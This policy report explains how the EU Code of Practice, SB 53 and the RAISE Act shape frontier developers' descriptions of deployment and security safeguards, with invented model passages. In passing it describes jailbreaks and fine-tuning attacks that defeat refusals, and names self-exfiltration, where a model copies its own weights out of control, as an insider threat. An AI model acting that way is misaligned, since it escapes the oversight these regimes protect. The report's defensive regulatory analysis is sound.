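# How the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Require AI Developers to Describe Their Safeguards

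## The three regimes and what makes a safeguard description specific

Developers of the most capable AI models publish documents on how they keep those models from contributing to mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Until 2025 they did so voluntarily. Three regimes now shape what goes into the documents: the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the European Union's AI Act; California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53; and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Each depends on developers describing their safeguards, and these descriptions can range from one reassuring adjective to a page of test results.

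### Basic terms

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The two state laws define it as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold uses computation as a proxy for danger. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, but dangerous abilities show up only in tests.

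A framework is a developer's document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks use tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. For example, OpenAI's "High" tier for biology covers models that give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The developer tests a model, compares the results with its tiers, and adds the safeguards required for the tier reached. If those safeguards are not ready, most frameworks call for holding back the release.

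There are two kinds of safeguards, which the legal texts mostly call "mitigations". Deployment safeguards guard against harmful use or behaviour of a model that people can already access, such as when a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Security safeguards protect the model itself from theft, leakage or tampering, especially its weights, the numbers learned in training. For example, a company might require a second employee's approval before anyone can copy the weights. Deployment safeguards depend on security safeguards, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's refusals and filters.

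### Voluntary beginnings

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. All twelve frameworks included deployment safeguards, and eleven included protection of model weights. These counts show only whether an element is present, and a common criticism of the frameworks was that they promised safeguards without specifying them. In Amazon's framework, for example, when a model crosses a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". That sentence names no safeguards, though other passages may. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced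 the thresholds and procedures in its framework as ones it "may utilize".

Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds in its framework on the grounds that the understanding of frontier risks was still at an early stage and that developers needed flexibility across different models. That is a reasonable argument for loosely worded thresholds but a weaker one for loosely worded safeguards, since a company can usually name a filter that it already runs.

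### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its Article 55 puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. They must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to show how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns Article 55, and "the Code" below means that chapter.

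Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties in Article 55 are mandatory. Signatories can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show it some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter probably has no practical effect on many of the smaller signatories, because it applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta had not signed any part of the Code by the end of July 2026.

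The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market from that date, but the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began then, as scheduled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a recent package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date. The AI Office can now demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and in serious cases ask a provider to withdraw a model. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

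On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier* (2026), the amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act "neatly into alignment with California". The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

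SB 53 and the RAISE Act both place some duties on every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. In New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out, these developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. A smaller company could therefore train a frontier model without having to publish any description of its safeguards. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators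 raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which widened this gap, and dropped a requirement for independent audits, to meet opponents' concerns.

The state laws also cover a narrower set of dangers than the European rules. Both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU regime covers more models than any current state law and more risks, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.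 A developer that wants one framework for all three regimes therefore has to address the risks on the European list.

| | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with Article 55 | Binding | Binding |
| Who must have a framework | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same as SB 53 |
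| In force | Article 55 since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcer | AI Office | California Attorney General | New York Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The New York regulator can issue rules to implement the act, a power with no Californian counterpart. It could use those rules to ask for more detail than the statute does.

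Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), it is the first state law to require outside audits, which large developers must commission every year from 2028.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws, and the White House wants it to. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single national framework. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would preempt state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would put a duty of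 care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. KPMG said in August that it was still unclear whether anyone would challenge the California, New York or Illinois laws under the executive order. Developers have to plan for SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand, and preemption would not change their European duties.

### The five-question test

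None of the three regimes defines what makes a description of a safeguard specific. The test below was written for this report and has no legal standing. It consists of five questions to ask about any passage that promises a safeguard. The example sentences are invented, and the precise ones together describe a single imaginary safeguard meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons.

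| Question | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure:** what does the developer do? | "We will apply appropriate safeguards." | "A classifier, a second AI model, reads every prompt and reply and blocks those that help someone produce a biological weapon." |
| **Trigger:** at what tier or event does the measure apply? | "We strengthen protections as capabilities grow." | "The classifier runs from the first day that anyone outside the company can use a model at our High tier for biology." |
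| **Standard:** how strong must it be, and against whom? | "Our safeguards are robust." | "A person with a biology degree and three months to try must get past the classifier on no more than 2 percent of our test requests." |
| **Evidence:** how will the developer show that it works? | "We test our safeguards regularly." | "Before release, an outside team spends 300 hours attacking the classifier, and we publish its success rate." |
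| **Exceptions:** who may depart from it, and on what grounds? | "We may adjust our approach where circumstances warrant." | "Only the chief safety officer may switch the classifier off, only for vetted vaccine laboratories, and must record the reason the same day." |

Amazon's sentence about "appropriate safeguards" does better on this test than it first appears to, because it states that the safeguards are triggered when evaluations show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. It does not specify the measure, the standard, the evidence or the exceptions. Assessing each element separately is more useful than calling the whole sentence "vague", because the drafter can then see what to add.

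The standard is the hardest of the five to write. A safeguard that is robust against a curious teenager may not be robust against a foreign intelligence service, so a standard needs to specify an attacker as well as a level of robustness. It does not always need a number. Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, defines one of its tiers by the help a model gives to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. A safeguard's standard can describe its attacker in the same way.

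Too much public detail about a security safeguard can help a thief, and both state laws allow developers to redact published documents on grounds that include cybersecurity and trade secrets. A precisely described safeguard can also be weak. If the imaginary company above had allowed a failure rate of 60 percent, its sentence would still have passed the test.

### Describing a safeguard and adopting one

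That last problem shows the difference between requiring a developer to describe its safeguards in detail and requiring it to adopt particular ones. If a law requires only a description, "we run no filter on this model" could be an acceptable answer, provided it is true.

California has tried both requiring a particular safeguard and requiring developers to describe their safeguards. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement. SB 53 is mostly about description. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) opens with findings that state an intent "to create more transparency" and add, in the same sentence, that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.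 The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, contains nearly the same sentence. The difference between the two approaches is clearest in outside review. In California and New York, a large developer must disclose how far it used third-party evaluators and may truthfully report that it used none, while in Illinois it will have to hire an auditor.

The case for requiring only description is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for that reason. A statute that named today's best filter might oblige companies to keep running it after something better had replaced it. But description alone lets the company decide which safeguard to use and how strong it should be.

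The state laws reduce that weakness by requiring a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as write and publish it. Legislators do not choose the safeguard, but the company is legally bound to it once it has written it down. Precise descriptions therefore carry more legal force, which gives companies a motive to avoid writing them.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to reduce systemic risks and protect their models, regardless of what they write in their documents. The AI Office can order corrective measures if it finds the protection inadequate. A provider with a vague framework therefore still needs adequate safeguards, but may find it harder to convince the regulator that it has them.

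## What the EU Code asks developers to say about deployment safeguards

A provider that signs the Code makes its case to the AI Office in more than one document. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments, each with one or more numbered "measures". Four of these measures call for a description of deployment safeguards, and the descriptions differ in level of detail, intended reader and deadline.

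| Document | What it must contain on deployment safeguards | Reader | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (Measure 1.1) | "High-level description" of the safeguards needed at each tier | AI Office, without redactions | Within five business days of approval |
| Model Report (Measure 7.3) | All safeguards in place, how they meet the Code's standard, and their limitations | AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them | By the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with permission |
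| File for inspection (Measure 10.1) | "Detailed description" of the safeguards in place | AI Office, if it asks | Kept for at least ten years after release |
| Public summary (Measure 10.2) | High-level description, minus sensitive details | Anyone | Only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The Code's glossary does not define "high-level" or "detailed", so a drafter has to infer from the surrounding rules how much each term requires.

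### The framework

Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description of the safeguards that a provider would need once a model reaches each tier. The description can be as brief as this invented example: "At our High tier for biology we filter prompts and replies, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and reserve some functions for vetted users." On the five-question test, the example outlines the safeguards and gives the trigger. It gives no standard, evidence or exceptions, but Measure 1.1 does not require them. Amazon's promise of "appropriate safeguards" would probably still fall short, because Measure 1.1 requires a description of what the safeguards are.

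Measure 4.1 requires providers to define measurable tiers, based on model capabilities, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. At least one tier for each risk must be higher than any the model has reached. Together with Measure 1.1, this obliges a provider to describe safeguards that it does not need yet. The provider must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, which shows roughly how long it has to prepare the next safeguards.

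Measure 4.1 also requires the provider to justify why its use of the tiers keeps each risk acceptable. The assessment must include a safety margin that allows for the chance that someone bypasses or disables a safeguard. A company can hardly defend a margin for a filter's failure without some account of how strong the filter is, so the requirement encourages the drafter to set a standard. This pressure is limited because only the tiers have to be measurable, and the Code accepts purely qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate".

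Providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but have to do so in advance, as CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out. Measure 1.3 still lets a provider amend its framework as long as it records how and why in a changelog, and the AI Office would see the change within five business days. CSET's claim that providers cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a release is therefore slightly too strong.

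The AI Office receives the framework unredacted under Measure 1.4. Confidentiality rules bind the AI Office, so there is much less reason to worry that detail in its copy will help attackers. The provider must approve its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, so the AI Office should have the document before release. The Code does not make release depend on the office's approval.

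### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and requires the provider to take into account how it releases the model. It gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of this pressure. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model fails to refuse it. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further on chosen examples until it stops refusing. The release strategy matters most when anyone can download the weights, because users can then retrain the model as well as bypass its filters.

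The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the provider relies on best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers accept as the best at a given time, and the state of the art goes beyond it. One of the Code's recitals, the opening paragraphs that guide its interpretation, adds that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The standard therefore rises as the industry's methods improve, so a filter that was appropriate in 2025 may not be in 2027, even if neither the filter nor the model has changed. To show that a safeguard is appropriate, a drafter needs to compare it with what other developers use.

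The measure then lists eight examples of deployment safeguards:

1. Cleaning the training data, for instance to remove material that could teach a model to misreport its own reasoning.
2. Monitoring and filtering what users send to the model and what it sends back.
3. Changing the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse certain requests.
4. Opening access in stages, for example to vetted users first, or holding back the weights at the start.
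5. Giving other companies and users tools to reduce the risks.
6. Techniques that offer quantitative guarantees, with high assurance, about how the model will behave.
7. Techniques that make it safer for many AI agents to interact, such as identifiers for models and tools for monitoring incidents.
8. Emerging methods, such as making a model's written reasoning transparent or defending against a model that undermines its other safeguards.

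The Code prescribes no particular deployment safeguard. The ones it lists, such as output filters, are only "examples", joined by "and/or", so providers may use any or none of them. Robustness under attack is compulsory, however, because it follows the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing the minimum that a term requires. The Code is stricter on security, where a provider that departs from the listed measures must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective.

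Commitment 5 of the Code requires safeguards that keep systemic risk acceptable, but it doesn't prescribe the safeguards, and providers write their own criteria for "acceptable". In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office enforces the Code using definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare. This objection applies more to the acceptable level of risk than to robustness, because the Code requires providers to test robustness.

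Appendix 3.3 requires providers to assess how well their deployment safeguards work, including under attack, with techniques that are at least state of the art. The more a provider relies on a safeguard in deciding to accept a risk, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. Suppose a company finds that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but plans to release it anyway, almost entirely because a classifier blocks such help. The company would have to test the classifier thoroughly by attacking it. If the model knew too little biology to help anyone, light testing would be enough. Testers must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, how far people have already circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

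Appendix 3 also helps define the attacker by requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under study. Testers need adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. A provider that follows these rules will have a standard and evidence for each important safeguard, even if its framework doesn't mention them.

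### The Model Report

The results of this work go into the Model Report. Point 2 of Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe all the deployment safeguards it has implemented, how they meet the standard in Measure 5.1, and their limitations. For the imaginary biology classifier from the five-question test, the provider would have to:

- describe the classifier and every other deployment safeguard on the model, including the less impressive ones;
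- explain why it is robust enough, most naturally with the success rate of the outside team that attacked it;
- admit where it is weak, for instance that it reads text but not images.

The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to detect.

Measure 7.3 requires a "description" without specifying that it be detailed, but Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins. If that justification depends on a classifier, the provider has to describe the classifier in more than a phrase. The provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It could write, for example, "if a publicly known jailbreak defeats the classifier on more than 2 percent of our test requests". If such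 a condition occurs, Measure 7.6 requires an updated report. It is very difficult to write a condition like this without first deciding how strong the safeguard must be.

Several other items in the report let the AI Office check the description against evidence. The provider must:

- compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities;
- supply all results of evaluations that bear on the systemic risks, with an explanation of how it ran and scored them;
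- attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- list the topics on which it intends the model to refuse, and provide the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user writes anything;
- include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

The random samples may be the most valuable of these because they let readers judge whether a "refusal" still gave away the dangerous part of an answer. A company can describe its refusal rate in flattering terms without revealing this.

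The Code does not require providers to say who may switch a safeguard off or on what grounds. Measure 7.1 partly fills this gap by requiring the report to describe the versions of the model on the market or in use and how their safeguards differ. The report should therefore include any version with relaxed filters for vetted laboratories. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk have covered such trusted access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases. A description that covers only the standard product can miss the version with the weakest safeguards.

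A provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification under Measure 7.2 but need not include the list of safeguards under Measure 7.3. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator has a full account of its safeguards. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary.

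### The file for inspection and the public summary

Measure 10.1 is the only one of the four measures to use the words "detailed description" for deployment safeguards. The provider must keep this description on file and up to date, but has to hand it over only on request. Because this wording is stronger than that of Measure 7.3, a provider can argue that its Model Report may be briefer than the file. The file would be the natural place to list the kinds of content a classifier blocks, its blocking threshold, and the record of changes.

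The provider must also keep track of its key decisions on reducing risk and its reasons for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. It doesn't have to gather this second set of records in one place until the AI Office asks. A company that waits until then to write down its reasons will have to reconstruct them, so it makes sense to draft the detailed version first and condense it into the other three.

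The public receives the least information. Measure 10.2 requires a provider to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The provider may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, which roughly means that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and brings no materially different risk scenario.

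CSET regards this limited disclosure as a significant loss for public scrutiny. The measure does not specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so in practice the provider makes the first decision. The loss is smaller for large American developers, which SB 53 requires to publish a framework anyway, than for a European developer such as Mistral AI if it falls below the Californian thresholds.

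### What changed after the third draft

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) called for much more detail in the framework than the final Code, which came out four months later. The final Code calls for somewhat more detail in the Model Report than the draft did.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 | Effect |
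|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for each tier | Described "to the greatest level of detail possible" | "High-level description" | Looser |
| Limitations of safeguards | In the framework and the Model Report | In the Model Report | Looser |
| Standard for safeguards | Proportionate and state of the art | "Appropriate", including robust under attack | Mixed |
| Release in stages | Best efforts, as necessary | One of eight optional examples | Looser |
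| Detail in the Model Report | Enough for the AI Office to understand how the provider carried out its measures | No general test; a recital on proportionality | Looser |
| How safeguards meet the standard | No express duty to explain | Explanation required | Tighter |
| Risk with and without safeguards | Compared "as appropriate" | Compared in the Model Report, without that qualifier | Tighter |
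| Detailed file on safeguards | No separate file | Required, kept for ten years | Tighter |
| Publication, where necessary | Framework, and the Model Report or a summary of it | Summaries of both, with exemptions for similarly safe models | Looser |

The draft would also have required a provider's framework to explain how the provider would judge whether the safeguards for a tier were good enough, and under what conditions they could foreseeably fail. Where appropriate, the framework would have had to state that no safeguard for a tier existed yet. The final Measure 1.1 lists none of these points. Some of them appear in the Model Report, but that report comes when the model is ready for sale. An admission that no adequate safeguard exists is most useful a year earlier, when the company can still slow down or invest in a solution.

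The drafters also changed the regular review of the framework. The draft required providers to ask whether their framework contained "sufficient detail to evaluate its effectiveness". The final Code instead requires them to record any instances in which they failed to follow their framework, and why. This is an improvement, but its value depends on the framework's wording, since a company can easily follow a framework that commits it to little.

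It is harder to tell whether the standard became stricter. The draft required "state-of-the-art" safeguards, while the final text uses that phrase only in a recital and in the definition of "appropriate". On the other hand, the draft's two measures on choosing safeguards did not mention attacks. For a drafter, the final text's "robust under adversarial pressure" is the more useful phrase, because developers can test for it directly.

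### The dispute over high-level wording

The Code's recitals give two reasons for flexible wording. First, the level of detail in documents should be proportionate to the systemic risk, so a lower-risk model should need less paperwork. Second, the best methods for making models safe are still changing, and a provider that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should get credit for it.

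In the third draft, the drafters deleted the second draft's numerical performance indicators, explaining in the notes that providers could meet several of them without serving their purpose. One deleted indicator counted the engineering hours a company spent drawing out a model's abilities, which would have rewarded long hours over good results.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of the draft overly complex and inflexible and warned that they would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit.

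Other critics thought the drafters had already given up too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the safeguards in the third draft had been "considerably diluted" since the first, and the framework clause was loosened further after that. As a result, according to GovAI, providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risk, which makes it difficult for the AI Office to compare them. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices visible without dictating them.

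Her proposal shows the weakness in the drafters' case. Changing methods do not justify describing a filter that already runs in little detail, and the third draft already allowed for change by asking only for as much detail as the current state of the science permitted. The drafters' best reply is that a framework covers models that do not exist yet, and a company cannot honestly describe a filter it has not built. This justifies leaving out detail about distant tiers, but not about tiers that the company's models have already reached.

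Supporters of the Code usually compare it with the AI Act or with industry practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) praises it for turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards, and CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. Both claims are compatible with the critics' view, since the Code is much more specific than Article 55 of the Act but less specific about frameworks than its own third draft.

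### Guidance from the AI Office

Official guidance could settle what "high-level" and "detailed" mean, because providers must interpret the Code in line with any guidance that the AI Office issues on the Act. By early December 2026 the AI Office appeared to have published no template or guidance on how to describe deployment safeguards, though it had covered related subjects. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a template for serious incidents in November 2025. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist for the first of that commitment's three measures. A similar checklist for Measure 7.3 would answer many of a drafter's questions.

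The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make their use of the Code consistent. Mätzler sees the Office's first requests for information as a further clue to what the Office expects.

Until official guidance arrives, drafters can borrow from an example framework that METR (2025) has released for anyone to copy, based mainly on the Code. It has separate headings for deployment safeguards, security safeguards and the effectiveness of both, so it leaves more space for evidence than Measure 1.1 requires. METR cautions that the example may not fully adhere to the Code.

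GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* covers a different part of the Model Report, the account of how a model should behave, but its test for completeness also works well for safeguards. Under that test, the account must include every intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk. The paper suggests looking for omissions by comparing the account with the provider's advertisements, framework and evaluations. For a safeguard, a drafter would have to include any detail that, if it changed, would noticeably change the risk. For the imaginary classifier, that means the languages it covers and the customers who can use the model without it, but not the name of the software it runs on.

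## What the EU Code asks developers to say about security safeguards

The Code's security safeguards are closer to compulsory than its eight deployment safeguards, which are examples that a developer need not use. Appendix 4 sets 25 security objectives, each with one or more named safeguards, and a signatory must either adopt those safeguards or use others that achieve the same objective. The Code is therefore far more specific about preventing model theft than about preventing misuse by customers.

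The legal basis is Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, describes this duty under the Code as ongoing and dependent on the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025, though attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways, such as by getting into Microsoft's email systems.

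The difference in detail probably comes from the age of the two fields. Very specific rules can go out of date, as the think tank interface notes, but this is less of a risk for encryption and access control, which have had decades to settle and are covered by detailed standards from bodies such as ISO and NIST. Defences against jailbreaks are a few years old and still changing.

### The Security Goal

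Measure 6.1 requires a developer to specify which attackers its safeguards should withstand, which the Code calls the Security Goal. The goal must cover non-state external threats, insider threats and any other attackers the developer expects. In setting it, the developer must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

The Code's glossary defines a non-state external threat as a hostile operation by attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. The attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target company when they start. This description would fit a well-organised criminal gang but not an intelligence service.

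The Code's definition of insider threats covers disloyal employees, senior managers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy their own weights out of the developer's control, which the Code calls self-exfiltration. It also covers accidental leaks.

Neither definition clearly covers a gang that has bought a working employee login. The gang already has access, so it falls outside the first definition. It probably falls under the second, which covers hostile operations by people with access to sensitive resources, but a drafter would do well to mention stolen logins explicitly. The first definition is also framed in numbers of people and euros, and AI tools may let five attackers do the work of ten. The word "comparable" leaves room to consider what attackers can do rather than how many there are.

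A Security Goal could read like this invented example:

> "We protect the weights of models at our High tier against criminal groups of about ten professionals with several months and €1 million to spend, against any single employee or contractor, including administrators, and against the model itself. We do not expect a foreign intelligence service to target these models, and our safeguards would probably not stop one that did."

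The last sentence is the most open to challenge. The Code does not mention states, so the Security Goal has to cover them only if the developer expects them to attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, advanced closed models are attractive targets for attackers, including nation-states, and AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced of them. A developer of one of the world's strongest models would therefore struggle to defend the sentence. But if it listed intelligence services, it would have to protect against them, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls one of the hardest problems in AI security. This gives developers a reason to list as few expected attackers as they can.

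The Code does not require a particular level on any outside scale either. Measure 7.3 mentions *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, but only as one example of guidance that a developer can compare its safeguards with. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, reads the Code's minimum as "essentially security level three", which he explains as protection against all non-state attackers, including insiders. An example framework from METR, which appears to follow the Code's third draft, included a commitment to at least RAND's third level by name. The final Code describes the attackers in its own words, so a drafter has to describe them too and can add the RAND level as a cross-reference.

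### The five parts of Appendix 4

Each entry in Appendix 4 pairs an objective, such as preventing unauthorised copying, with the safeguards that a developer should use to achieve it.

| Part | Objectives | Some of the listed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | 4 | Multi-factor authentication; email filters against phishing; regular software updates |
| 4.2 Protecting the weights | 6 | A registry of every device and location where weights are stored; encryption with at least 256-bit security; restricted entry to data centres |
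| 4.3 Interfaces to the weights | 4 | Explicit authorisation of people and software, checked at least every six months; security reviews of interface code; limits on how fast data can leave |
| 4.4 Insiders | 4 | Background checks; training on how to recognise insider threats; sandboxes around models |
| 4.5 Assurance | 7 | Outside security reviews; red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker; intrusion detection on all networks and devices |

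The first part covers measures that any bank's IT department would recognize. The second is more specific to AI and covers protecting the model's weights during storage, transport and use. The weights are hardest to protect during use, because a computer generally has to decrypt them to run the model. The Code addresses this with confidential computing, in which the processor works inside a sealed area (a "trusted execution environment") that the machine's other software cannot read. *AI Security Priorities* describes this as insufficient for some settings, such as highly sensitive national security work, and proposes purpose-built hardware with no operating system for an attacker to exploit.

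The limits on outgoing data in part 4.3 rely on the weights being large. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the developer caps the interface at one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them through that interface, which gives the security team time to notice.

Part 4.4 treats the model as a possible insider threat. The Code lists sandboxes as the safeguard against self-exfiltration. A sandbox is a closed environment, such as a virtual machine, that limits what a model can reach when it runs code. Outside testers' access to the model is also subject to this part's rule on background checks.

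Appendix 4 contains only two numerical minimums, the 256 bits and the six months. Elsewhere it uses words such as "strong", "regular" and "frequent". On the five-question test, it therefore mostly specifies the measure. The standard comes from the Security Goal, and the evidence comes from part 4.5. If a developer copied the appendix word for word as its description, the AI Office would still not know how often "frequent" red-teaming takes place or what the testers found.

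### Replacing a listed safeguard

Measure 6.2 lets a developer depart from a listed safeguard, for example because of its organisation or digital infrastructure. The developer must then implement an alternative that achieves the same objective and, under point 3 of Measure 7.3, justify that alternative in the Model Report.

Take the entry on stored weights. Its objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and in transit. The listed safeguard is encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer. Suppose a company rents its servers and would rather keep the keys in a hardware security module, a separate tamper-resistant device that serves many machines. Its justification might read:

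> "We encrypt all weights in storage and in transit with 256-bit keys. Our one departure from Appendix 4.2, point 3, is that we keep the keys in two hardware security modules instead of on a chip in each server, because we rent our servers and replace them often. A server must prove its identity to obtain a key, which expires after an hour, so a stolen disk cannot be read without a working server. No single administrator can export a key or approve a new server. In May an outside team tried for four weeks to extract a key, first as intruders and then with an administrator's login, and failed. An attacker who took over an approved server could still read the weights there, and our safeguards for weights in use address that case."

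The invented company says which part of the entry it is replacing and keeps the rest. It explains how the substitute addresses the attackers in its Security Goal, an outside group and an insider, and reports a test against both. It also states the substitute's limits. A developer that wrote only "we use an industry-standard key management solution of equivalent strength" would leave the AI Office to work all of this out.

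Some substitutes would not meet the objective. For example, the company would fall short if it left its stored weights unencrypted and relied on guards at the data centre, because the guards would stop burglars but not an intruder who came in over the network.

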